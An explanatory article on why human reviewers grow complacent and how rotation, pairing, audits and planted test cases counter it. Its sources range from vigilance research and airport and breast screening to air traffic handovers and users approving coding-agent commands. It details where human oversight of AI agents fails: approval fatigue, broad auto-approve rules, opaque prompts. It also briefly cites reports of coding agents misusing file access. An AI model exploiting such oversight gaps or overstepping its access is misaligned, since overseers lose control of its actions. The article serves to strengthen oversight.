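# Rotating, pairing and auditing human overseers to prevent complacency

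## Why one person's scrutiny slackens

In human oversight, a person checks the output or actions of a machine or another person, and can stop or correct them. Air traffic control, breast screening, banking, inspection and software development all depend on it. Overseers, or reviewers, have a well-documented tendency to check less thoroughly over time when the thing under review is mostly reliable. Psychologists call it complacency when someone checks a system less than its real error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable so far. Organisations counter it mainly by rotating reviewers, adding a second reviewer, auditing a sample of past reviews, and calibrating reviewers on cases with known answers.

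The weakness also affects people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (spring 2026) reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many routine requests approve new ones without really reading them.

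Neither percentage alone proves inattention. Suppose two users each review the same 1,000 requests, 10 of which are dangerous. The first rejects 9 dangerous requests and 61 harmless ones, and the second rejects 1 dangerous request and 69 harmless ones. Both have approved 93%, but their catch rates, the share of real errors that a reviewer detects, are 90% and 10%. (The miss rate is one minus the catch rate.) Their false alarm rates, the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly flags, are nearly the same, at about 6% and 7%. A flawless reviewer would have approved 99%, so whether 93% is high depends on how many requests deserved a refusal.

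Measuring a catch rate requires knowing the right answers beforehand. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic therefore had one permission prompt partway through each session show a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify handing approvals to an automated classifier. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, so developers on real projects may well do better.

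The share of testers who caught the command fell from 17% to 5%, and that fall is slackening. But roughly five in six missed it even early on, and keeping testers as alert as they were at the start would not have prevented those misses.

### Tiredness, habituation and familiarity

A fall like that can have several causes, and Anthropic's test can't separate them, because time on the task and the number of prompts increased together. The testers may have been tired, or they may have got used to a system that had given them no trouble for 50 prompts. In an organisation, a reviewer may also go easy on people or a system they know. The cause matters because rest should cure tiredness, but it should do little for a reviewer who has learned that the system is usually right, and nothing for one who trusts a colleague they have known for ten years.

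Psychologists first studied tiredness. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth set out to learn how long British airborne radar operators could usefully watch their screens. In his test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one per second, but skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements. Participants had to report the skips. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection dropped sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but a break at that point restored it completely.

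This fall in detection over time on a monitoring task is called the vigilance decrement. Shalev calls the decline in Mackworth's data drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, puts it at about 10% over the first half-hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth also found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, whereas telling them how they were performing reduced or removed the decrement. Half an hour is not a universal limit, though. Mackworth's observers had to judge one movement every second and could not slow the pointer down, whereas somebody reading a change to a program can stop and think.

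Time on task is also not enough to explain the decline. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, a 2021 experiment, kept the task and its duration the same and varied only how often a target appeared. People with 16 targets per block started by missing 29% of them and settled at about 17%, while people with two targets per block started at 40% and ended as high as 76%. With so few targets, the figure for any single block is unreliable, but the second group's miss rate rose over the same period in which the first group's fell. Here the rarity of targets itself made people miss more of them, which researchers call the prevalence effect.

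Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the founding experiment on complacency in 1993. They compared how well operators detected automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant and when it varied. After about 20 minutes, detection was substantially worse when reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, operators detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. In this experiment, then, complacency required both constant reliability and other work to do at the same time, not just 20 minutes of watching. A developer who approves an agent's commands in the middle of a project works under similar conditions.

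Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute the pattern to how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people withdraw it from the automated one, which seems to need it least. They tie complacency to automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A biased reviewer may overlook a problem that the machine failed to flag, or follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Their conclusions make a remedy harder to design, because they found that practice does not cure complacency in novices or experts, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias in individuals or teams.

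These experiments didn't test the effect of familiarity, because the participants had no long history with what they were watching. The closest evidence in the data on agents is the use of standing permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Convenience surely explains some of this. Whatever the motive, the rule extends one day's trust to every later day, so the commands it covers run without a prompt even when the user is well rested.

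### Lost sensitivity or a higher threshold

A reviewer who flags less than before may have become worse at telling errors from sound work. That is a loss of sensitivity. Or the reviewer may see the difference as well as ever but demand more evidence before raising a flag, in which case the threshold has gone up. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, separates the two by looking at the false alarm rate together with the catch rate. Its measure of sensitivity is

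d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The table shows an invented reviewer who judges 1,000 items, 100 of which contain an error.

| | Errors caught (of 100) | Sound items flagged (of 900) | Total flags | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 45 | 125 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Later, if sensitivity fell | 50 | 45 | 95 | 5% | 1.6 |
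| Later, if the threshold rose | 50 | 6 | 56 | 0.7% | 2.5 |

Either change lowers the catch rate from 80% to 50%. An organisation can tell which one took place only if it records wrongly flagged items as well as missed errors.

Vigilance researchers have argued since the early 1960s about which change explains the decrement. According to Klein and Feltmate, reviews had found by the late 1970s that a stricter threshold often accounted for the whole decline. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in a wide range of tasks, but critics replied that many of these losses may be artefacts of very low false alarm rates. The table shows how that can happen. A reviewer who wrongly flags only 6 sound items can make at most 6 fewer false alarms, so if the threshold rises further, nearly all of the visible change is in missed errors, which looks like lost sensitivity.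 *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that some recent studies designed to separate the components found robust evidence for a stricter threshold and for lapses of attention, but not for lost sensitivity. The rise in threshold is better established, though Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to dismiss sensitivity loss altogether.

A higher threshold can also be reasonable. *Vigilance and Target Detection* proposes that observers gradually learn how rare the signals are and adjust to that. If errors are rare and do little harm, flagging less is sensible, and reviewers are complacent only when they check less than the real error rate warrants. But reviewers learn the error rate mostly from the errors they notice, so one who misses most of them will conclude that there are hardly any.

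### What people do when they supervise agents

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which passed the checks, in the other two. Participants resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects, even though the instructions warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

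In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work, and in five others participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't understand what it meant. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. A reviewer's own sense of having been careful enough is therefore a poor guide to when they need help.

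Tiredness doesn't explain these results. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session. The researchers then showed them how their first three solutions had turned out, and in the second half they resolved 51%, even as their physiological arousal gradually fell. Practice may account for part of the gain, but a vigilance decrement would have produced a decline.

Habituation may set in quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right. If it holds up in a larger study, a single success can undo most of the alertness that a failure brings.

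A reviewer can also be attentive but lack the information needed to judge a request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, and judged that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically. In 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the collection consists entirely of harm and discovered flaws, it cannot show how often such prompts mislead people, but it suggests that inattention does not explain every bad approval.

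Figures from Anthropic are also consistent with this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap does not measure scrutiny alone. Still, the rejection rate for plans shows that users continue to read at least some of what the agent sends them.

### Which remedy answers which cause

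Shift rotation replaces the person on watch after a set time to counter tiredness, and Mackworth's findings on breaks are the best reason to expect it to work. Assignment rotation counters familiarity by changing which reviewer checks which person, team or system. It should do less against habituation, because a reviewer who moves to an equally reliable system will soon learn that errors are rare there too.

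Reviewers who have habituated need calibration exercises, in which they judge cases with known answers and then learn how they did. These exercises can correct a false belief about how common errors are and show whether the problem is a reviewer's threshold or sensitivity. Given Parasuraman and Manzey's warning about training, a lecture on staying alert is probably useless. Feedback on performance has worked better, both with Mackworth's clock and, less certainly, with the coding agent.

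In pairing, a second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, but does not make the first one more attentive. A catch is less likely if both have got used to the same system, or if each leaves the work to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. In a second-reviewer audit, someone re-examines a sample of decisions that they did not make. This comes too late to stop a bad action, but it provides an estimate of the catch rate, which approval counts cannot, and gives reviewers a reason to expect that someone will notice their misses.

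None of these measures helps when the prompt is opaque. A reviewer who sees `python3 setup.py` doesn't know what the script will do, even if they are rested, newly assigned and well calibrated. A second reviewer won't know either, and an auditor a week later won't know what it did unless somebody recorded which files it changed.

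## Testing reviewers with cases whose answers are known

An organisation that wants to try any of these remedies should first measure its reviewers' catch rate. Suppose a team flagged twelve errors per month before a new rota and eight per month after it. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the system may have made fewer errors, and the team can't tell which from the number of flags alone. It can find out by testing reviewers with cases whose answers are known, but only if it started the tests before it changed the rota.

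Real errors are usually too rare to serve as a test of reviewers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America. A reader who examines 5,000 sets of images a year will therefore encounter 15 to 20 cancers, and may not learn for years which ones they missed.

An organisation can test reviewers with known cases in two ways. It can plant errors in the live queue without telling reviewers which cases are planted, or it can hold calibration exercises, in which reviewers know they are being tested. Planted errors can reveal complacency because they show how reviewers perform during ordinary work, while calibration exercises show what reviewers can do when they are trying. A reviewer who does well in the exercises but badly on the planted errors probably isn't looking hard enough at work. A reviewer who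 does badly on both may lack the skill, which rest and rotation won't provide.

### How airports plant threats

Many airports plant threats in their baggage queues with a technology called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked over four years at a European airport:

1. The airport kept two libraries of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each library held about 1,000 images, with four views of every item.
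2. As passengers' bags went through the machine, the software occasionally merged one of these images into the picture of a real bag, at a random position. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, and this one aimed for 2.9%.
3. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the screen immediately showed whether the threat was a projection.
4. If it was, the screener had to examine the same bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosive.
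5. The system recorded each projection as a hit or a miss.

Under a European Union regulation, screeners at many airports have to retrain and pass a test before going back to work if their hit rate on these known cases falls below a minimum (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Some airports also attach rewards or penalties to the scores.

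Buser and colleagues checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose hit rate on projections was one standard deviation above the average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which raises the chance from 79% to about 85%. Hit rates were higher on projections than on the covert tests, though, so a screener who catches 90% of projections probably catches a smaller share of real threats. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

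### Whether planting helps people find real errors

Planting errors makes them less rare, so it might also counter the prevalence effect. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this effect. In 2005, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts, they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. In 2007 they tried seven ways to lower the miss rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection of the rare targets was short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants received feedback.

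*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons. They judged 1,000 images without feedback, 2% of which contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the blocks had only lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

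Two later experiments were more encouraging. One tested specialists who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and the other, which Wolfe's group published in 2013, tested airport screeners. In both, bursts lowered the threshold and raised d′, and the threshold stayed lower in the rare-target trials that followed. However, Chen and Howe report that the effect wears off within a few dozen trials. A reviewer who handles 200 items a day would therefore need several bursts daily, and the bursts in the 2007 experiment added 40% to the number of images.

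Scattering the extra targets through the queue avoids that gap between bursts. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls. The students did 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. In some blocks the researchers added 50 trials with a planted T and feedback afterwards. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when plants were added, whether in one burst or scattered. In two further experiments, scattered plants raised detection from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%, with hardly any false alarms.

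The gain depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the letters, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain this, because students looked first at shapes that resembled the planted letter they had seen most often and didn't inspect more of the display overall. If this carries over to other kinds of review, a team that plants only destructive shell commands will get better at noticing those, but perhaps no better at noticing an agent that emails a customer list to the wrong address. Becker and colleagues chose letters with no features in common, so the benefit may spread further among real errors that resemble one another, though I would not rely on that without a test.

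The students also saw planted targets far more often than an airport screener does. In the first experiment, plants made up a sixth of all trials and raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, whereas the airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. When one of two letters was planted in only about 5% of trials, the gain was small, and in one experiment it appeared only among students who received feedback. Feedback wasn't essential for the commonly planted letter, but Becker and colleagues recommend it because a reviewer who misses a plant and never hears about it has no reason to think errors are any more common.

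There is little evidence from working airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection, compared with those that had not. They add that performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it works or which settings work best.

Chen and Howe found drawbacks to planting targets in their own experiments. They compared pairs of observers who saw no plants with single observers for whom plants raised the share of targets from 4% to 44%. A further person checked disputed or flagged images. In the first experiment, observers who saw plants took 23 seconds on average to clear an image, against 13.5 seconds without them. In the second, which used shapes resembling tumours, the single observers' results had more hits and more false alarms, with about the same d′. Chen and Howe advised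 against a clinical trial. But they compared planting with using a second observer, so their result does not rule out that planting helps someone who works alone.

Another argument for planting cases, from economics, concerns reviewers' motives instead of their perception. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), David Rahman considered a monitor whose effort nobody else can observe. If the workers always behave, the monitor can report that all is well without looking and always be right, so no payment based on those reports can reward the effort of looking. Rahman's solution is for the employer to secretly ask a worker to misbehave now and then, and to reward the monitor for reporting it.

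A simplified calculation shows what this implies for a review queue. Let *c* be the effort of checking one item properly, *p* the share of items with a plant, and *R* the value to the reviewer of catching one. For a reviewer who cares only about the reward, checking is worthwhile if

*pR* > *c*.

If there are no planted or real errors to find, no reward for catching one is large enough to make checking worthwhile. If 2% of items contain a planted error, catching one must be worth more than 50 times the effort of a single check. The employer also has to penalise false alarms, or the reviewer could collect every reward by flagging everything. The formula overstates the problem because most reviewers have other reasons to do their work well. It also assumes that they can't recognise a planted error without doing the check.

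### Making plants hard to recognise

Airport screeners can sometimes tell when an image is a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. About a third had at least one of these problems.

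A follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), measured how much the flaws helped. Eighty-three screeners searched the same images in a simulation. They detected threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them about 6.5 percentage points more often, but only one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would have lowered the overall detection rate by about one point. Easy hiding places made a much bigger difference, as detection was about ten points lower when the researchers left out bags with simple contents. Someone designing planted errors should therefore worry less about small visual flaws than about whether the error is somewhere a real one would be.

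Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest projecting threats more often into moderately cluttered bags. Organisers can also prepare complete images of bags with threats inside and discard any that look wrong, but this works only where the screener can't see the actual bag. In code review, the nearest equivalent is a real error taken from an old incident and adapted to the current program. The organiser can then ask a colleague to pick out the planted cases from a mixed set without checking the code. If the colleague does better than chance, something other than the error is revealing which cases were planted.

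Even a realistic planted case loses its value if reviewers remember it. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, hit rates rose over the four years even though staff replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned the images, and the data can't separate these explanations. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

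### How often to plant, and how to remove a plant safely

No experiment has established a best rate for every kind of review. The airports' rate of 1% to 4% is a reasonable starting point for measuring detection, because it adds little work. The laboratory results suggest that improving detection may require a higher rate. That would take more of reviewers' time and would produce more false alarms for someone else to deal with if reviewers responded by lowering their threshold.

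Reviewers can know that some items are planted, as long as they cannot tell which ones. Screeners at the airport knew about the projections, and Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets.

A fake bomb projected onto a screener's image of a bag is safe because it exists only in the image. Planted cases in other kinds of review must also never take effect, whatever the reviewer decides. If a planted command appears in an agent's approval prompt, the software has to discard it even when the user clicks "approve". If a bug is planted in a program, an automatic block has to prevent its release, because a person relied on to remove the bug will eventually forget. The reviewer also has to judge the original item afresh, as the screener does with the bag, because a decision about the altered version doesn't settle whether the original is acceptable.

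Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback can mislead screeners who meet threats only as projections. When the screen shows that a bag contained no projection, they may assume the bag is safe, even though the threat they flagged could be real. An organisation should therefore treat every flag as genuine until the system confirms that it was a test, and investigate fully if it wasn't. Occasional covert tests with real objects help screeners to keep expecting real threats.

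Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, rotation or retraining. They did not test the proposal. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved a planted command, which shows that it is feasible to measure whether users catch planted errors. But each session had only one plant, so the study could not show whether regular planting makes users more careful. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation.

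### How many plants a measurement needs

A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted cases has a measured catch rate of 80%. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is about 67% to 89%, so a colleague who catches 36 of 50 may be just as good.

Detecting a change takes many more plants. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from catch rate *p*₁ to *p*₂ with the usual 5% significance test, a team needs roughly

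*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

plants in each of the two periods, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². For a fall from 80% to 70%, this comes to 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. The table also shows how many items reviewers would have to handle if 2.9% of them contained a plant.

| Fall in catch rate | Plants needed per period | Items reviewed per period |
|---|---|---|
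| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 37,600 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 10,000 |
| 80% to 60% | 78 | 2,700 |
| 80% to 50% | 36 | 1,200 |

Someone who reviews 50 items a day would need about 200 working days to see 290 planted test cases. Ten such reviewers would together see that many in 20 days, so a small organisation can track its team's catch rate from month to month, but not each person's. Monthly team rates are comparable only if the mix of reviewers and the difficulty of the planted cases stay about the same. The team's rate can also hide one reviewer who has stopped paying attention.

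Ranking individuals is a separate problem, for which researchers use a measure called reliability: the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. Guidelines suggest at least 0.7 for a first indication, and at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

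So if 100 plants give 0.7, then 200 give about 0.82. Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted the airport's data well. Reaching 0.7 took 93 projections per screener in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because by then most screeners had similarly high scores. Reaching 0.8 in the last half-year took 324, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that. An airport that used those six months of data to decide whom to retrain would have had too little data on most screeners.

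### Calibration sessions in breast screening

A compulsory scheme called PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) tests the UK's breast screening readers in sessions separate from their screening work. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes sets of 60 cases, available twice a year, that mix difficult cancers with normal and benign cases. Readers judge the images, then compare their answers with the laboratory findings and the opinion of an expert panel. The organisers contact readers who score far below their peers and offer them training.

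The answers are unusually reliable because biopsies have confirmed the cancers, and a case counts as normal only if the woman's images were still normal three years later. The sets also measure false alarms because they contain so many normal cases. The airport's system could not measure these, since it did not separate mistaken alarms from bags that screeners had correctly rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid. In October 2021, PERFORMS added an optional set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls, and 409 readers took it.

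Such a session can expose very large differences between readers. *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) reports how 110 readers from six countries did on a difficult set. The share of cancers they detected ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 78%. But the set had only 18 breasts with cancer, so the median reader caught 14 of 18, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 91%. One session can identify a reader who finds almost no cancers, but it can't rank ordinary readers. The readers were volunteers, and 157 of the 267 people invited did not complete the test, so their performance is unknown.

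It is harder to establish whether the scores track real performance. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography*, compared the cancers that 536 readers missed in PERFORMS with those they missed at work and a second reader caught, and found a correlation of 0.23. They conclude that the test accurately reflects real performance. That seems too strong, because such a correlation means that test scores account for only about 5% of the variation in what readers missed at work.

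The true correlation is probably stronger than that. Each reader misses few cancers that a colleague then catches, so chance strongly affects the real figures, and chance in either measure weakens the observed correlation. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the reliability were 0.6 for the test and 0.3 for the real figures (both numbers are invented), an observed correlation of 0.23 would imply a true one of about 0.54. A low score is therefore a good reason to look into someone's work, but not to take them off it.

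There is less evidence that the sessions improve readers' performance. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers around the year in which they first took a test set. Those who found more of the test cancers tended to improve their detection rate at work more, with a correlation of 0.69. Those who were better at clearing healthy cases tended to improve less. The study was observational, so it can't show that the sessions caused the improvement.

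### Signs that the test has stopped working

The clearest warning is a high score on planted errors alongside real errors that come to light later, through incidents or re-checks of past decisions. A few of these later discoveries prove little by themselves because they include only the reviewer's misses, so the organisation also has to count the real errors the reviewer caught. Suppose a reviewer caught 45 of 50 planted errors (90%). In the same period they flagged 18 real errors, and another 12 surfaced afterwards. They therefore caught at most 18 of 30 real errors (60%), and a smaller share if others remain undiscovered. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. The planted errors may be too easy or of the wrong kind, or the reviewer may have learned to recognise them.

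When reviewers catch most planted errors but still miss real ones, new plants can help to show why. If reviewers catch 95% of the old plants and 70% of new ones of similar difficulty, they have probably memorised the old ones. If they do equally well on both, the organiser should compare the plants with the errors that got through, looking for kinds of error that nobody has planted. If everyone on a team catches nearly every plant, the organiser can't tell which reviewers are better, and the plants may be too easy to reveal a decline until it is serious.

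Incentives can make a test less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people have a reason to aim for it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors has a reason to look for whatever distinguishes them from real errors, and to flag anything doubtful in case it was planted. Flagging too much will raise the false alarm rate, so an organisation should record that rate from the first day of planting.

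## Setting shift lengths and handling handovers

The hard part of shift rotation is choosing how long each watch should last. A person who stays on too long may tire, but every change puts somebody in charge who hasn't been following events. In Mackworth's clock experiment, detection fell after half an hour and recovered after a break, which supports short watches. But a person who took over the clock didn't need to know where the pointer had been. An air traffic controller who takes over a piece of airspace has to know which aircraft are climbing and which one the previous controller meant to turn in five minutes.

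### Errors in the first ten minutes

In American air traffic control, most operational errors are cases where aircraft come closer together than the rules allow because of something a controller did or failed to do. Software at en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, detects these cases, so the counts there don't depend on controllers reporting themselves.

*A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) examined 154 documents from 1960 to 2005 and found that a relatively high share of errors came in a controller's first 20 minutes on position. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) reported more errors in the first ten minutes than in any other ten-minute interval. If handovers are that dangerous, controllers should change places less often.

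These counts don't account for how many controllers are still working at each point. Everyone who signs on works the first minute, but few are still working at the hundredth, so the early minutes would have the most errors even if the risk never changed. Bailey and colleagues recognised the problem but could not correct for it, because labour agreements kept researchers from seeing the records of error-free work.

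*Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, 2012) draws on some of those records, covering 1,397,206 periods on position at six centres in 2006, during which 290 errors occurred. For each ten-minute interval, Bailey divided the number of errors by the number of controllers still on position when the interval began. The table gives the rates to one more digit than Bailey did and combines some of the later intervals.

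| Minutes on position | Errors | Share of all errors | Errors per 100,000 controllers still on position, per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 18% | 3.7 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 15% | 3.4 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 17% | 4.3 |
| 30–60 | 85 | 29% | 3.3 |
| 60–80 | 41 | 14% | 4.6 |
| 80–120 | 17 | 6% | 2.9 |
| Over 120 | 2 | 1% | not comparable |

The early peak almost vanishes. The rate in the first ten minutes is barely higher than in the second ten and lower than in the third. Bailey tentatively suggested that faulty handovers might account for 14 of the 52 earliest errors, but that figure comes from subtracting rounded rates. With the unrounded counts, the excess over the second interval is only four or five errors. (Bailey also describes the average rate of about four per 100,000 as the risk each time a controller signs on. It is the risk per ten minutes, and the risk per sign-on is about 21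 per 100,000.)

The evidence for fatigue is also weak. The error rate rises between 60 and 80 minutes, which Bailey thought might be due to tiredness. There were 41 errors in that period, compared with about 30 if the risk had been the same as at other times. Chance could explain the difference, especially as Bailey picked out those 20 minutes after seeing the results. The highest rate, between 110 and 120 minutes, is based on four errors.

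The rates also don't adjust for traffic. If supervisors tend to leave controllers in place when the sky is quiet, long stints will look safer than they are. A ten-minute interval could also hide a dangerous first minute or two. Bailey's figures still remove the main statistical reason for believing that the first ten minutes are exceptionally risky, but they don't prove that handovers and fatigue are harmless.

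### What a relief briefing can pass on

Controllers change over through a procedure called a position relief briefing. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014), from the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, sets out four stages:

1. The incoming controller reads the posted status information, then watches the traffic and listens to the radio while the outgoing controller is still working.
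2. The outgoing controller explains anything unusual, describes the traffic and says which aircraft are in radio contact. The incoming controller asks questions until the situation is clear.
3. The incoming controller states that they have taken over, and the outgoing controller notes the time.
4. The outgoing controller stays to check for anything they left out, watches how the position is running and calls for help if the new controller needs it.

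The outgoing and incoming controllers are equally responsible for making the briefing complete, and the procedure includes an instruction not to rush. A July 2026 amendment, described in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes* (2026), requires controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

The agency tried for years to reduce early errors by improving this briefing, but the first ten minutes after a handover still had the most errors. Bailey's later figures explain much of this. More controllers work the first ten-minute interval than the tenth, and a better checklist cannot change that. It may still have prevented some errors, but nobody would know. Schroeder and colleagues catalogued 222 initiatives to reduce operational errors between 1986 and 2005 and found little documentation to support claims that some had succeeded.

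Some evidence also suggests that the checklist addressed only part of the problem. Bailey and colleagues looked at 1,965 errors from 2001 to 2004. Investigators had listed the relief briefing as a cause in 455 of them, but the records showed what was wrong with the briefing in only 37. Just over half of those 37 errors happened in the first ten minutes. In that period, the incoming controller's failure to use information from the briefing was a factor almost twice as often as an incomplete briefing. A longer checklist can make a briefing more complete without ensuring that the incoming controller uses the information. The 37 cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, so the ratio is only weak evidence.

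A model of handovers that Bailey and colleagues adapted from European researchers suggests how this failure happens. Ideally, the incoming controller works out what the outgoing one was planning, predicts how traffic will move under that plan and only then adopts or changes it. But a controller who has worked the same airspace many times can skip these steps and rely on a general feel for it, and may then not know that a particular aircraft has to turn soon. A verbal briefing does not ensure that either controller has an accurate mental picture, as Bailey and Scarborough point out in *Position Transfers in en Route Air Traffic Control* (2007), so an investigator who plays back the recorded briefing will hear nothing wrong.

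The reason for the handover also matters. According to AeroSafety World's *A 'Charter' Member of the Safety Club* (2008), which summarises the same research, controllers who replaced a colleague usually did so when the workload was low and they had no need to hurry. Controllers who took over part of an overloaded colleague's work were often under time pressure. A planned rotation should therefore be safer than an emergency one, if the schedule lets people wait for a quiet moment.

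An organisation that designs its own handover could test understanding directly by asking the incoming person, before they take over, what they expect to happen next and what the outgoing person intended to do about it. A wrong answer would reveal a gap that a completed checklist conceals. It should also help if the outgoing person stays for several minutes after the change. Bailey and colleagues report that outgoing controllers generally watch their replacement for less than 30 seconds, which is too short to see whether a plan works.

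### Limits on the watch, and rest before it

American controllers may nominally spend at most two consecutive hours on position and ten consecutive hours on operational duty within 24 hours. In practice, en route controllers in Bailey's data averaged 55 minutes at a stretch. In April 2024, *Assessing Fatigue Risk in FAA Air Traffic Operations*, by the Scientific Expert Panel on Air Traffic Controller Safety, Work Hours, and Health, supported having a limit but did not defend the two-hour figure. It advised the FAA to find out whether a shorter or longer limit would suit today's traffic and technology, and whether one limit makes sense for every facility and time of day.

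The panel was much more definite about sleep. Many controllers worked the 2-2-1, or "rattler", a pattern of two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts, and then a midnight shift that began on the same day as the second morning shift. Each change to an earlier shift left less time to rest. Some controllers reported as little as three hours' sleep before the midnight shift, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). The panel urged the FAA to abolish the pattern and require enough time off before every shift, for example 10 to 12 hours.

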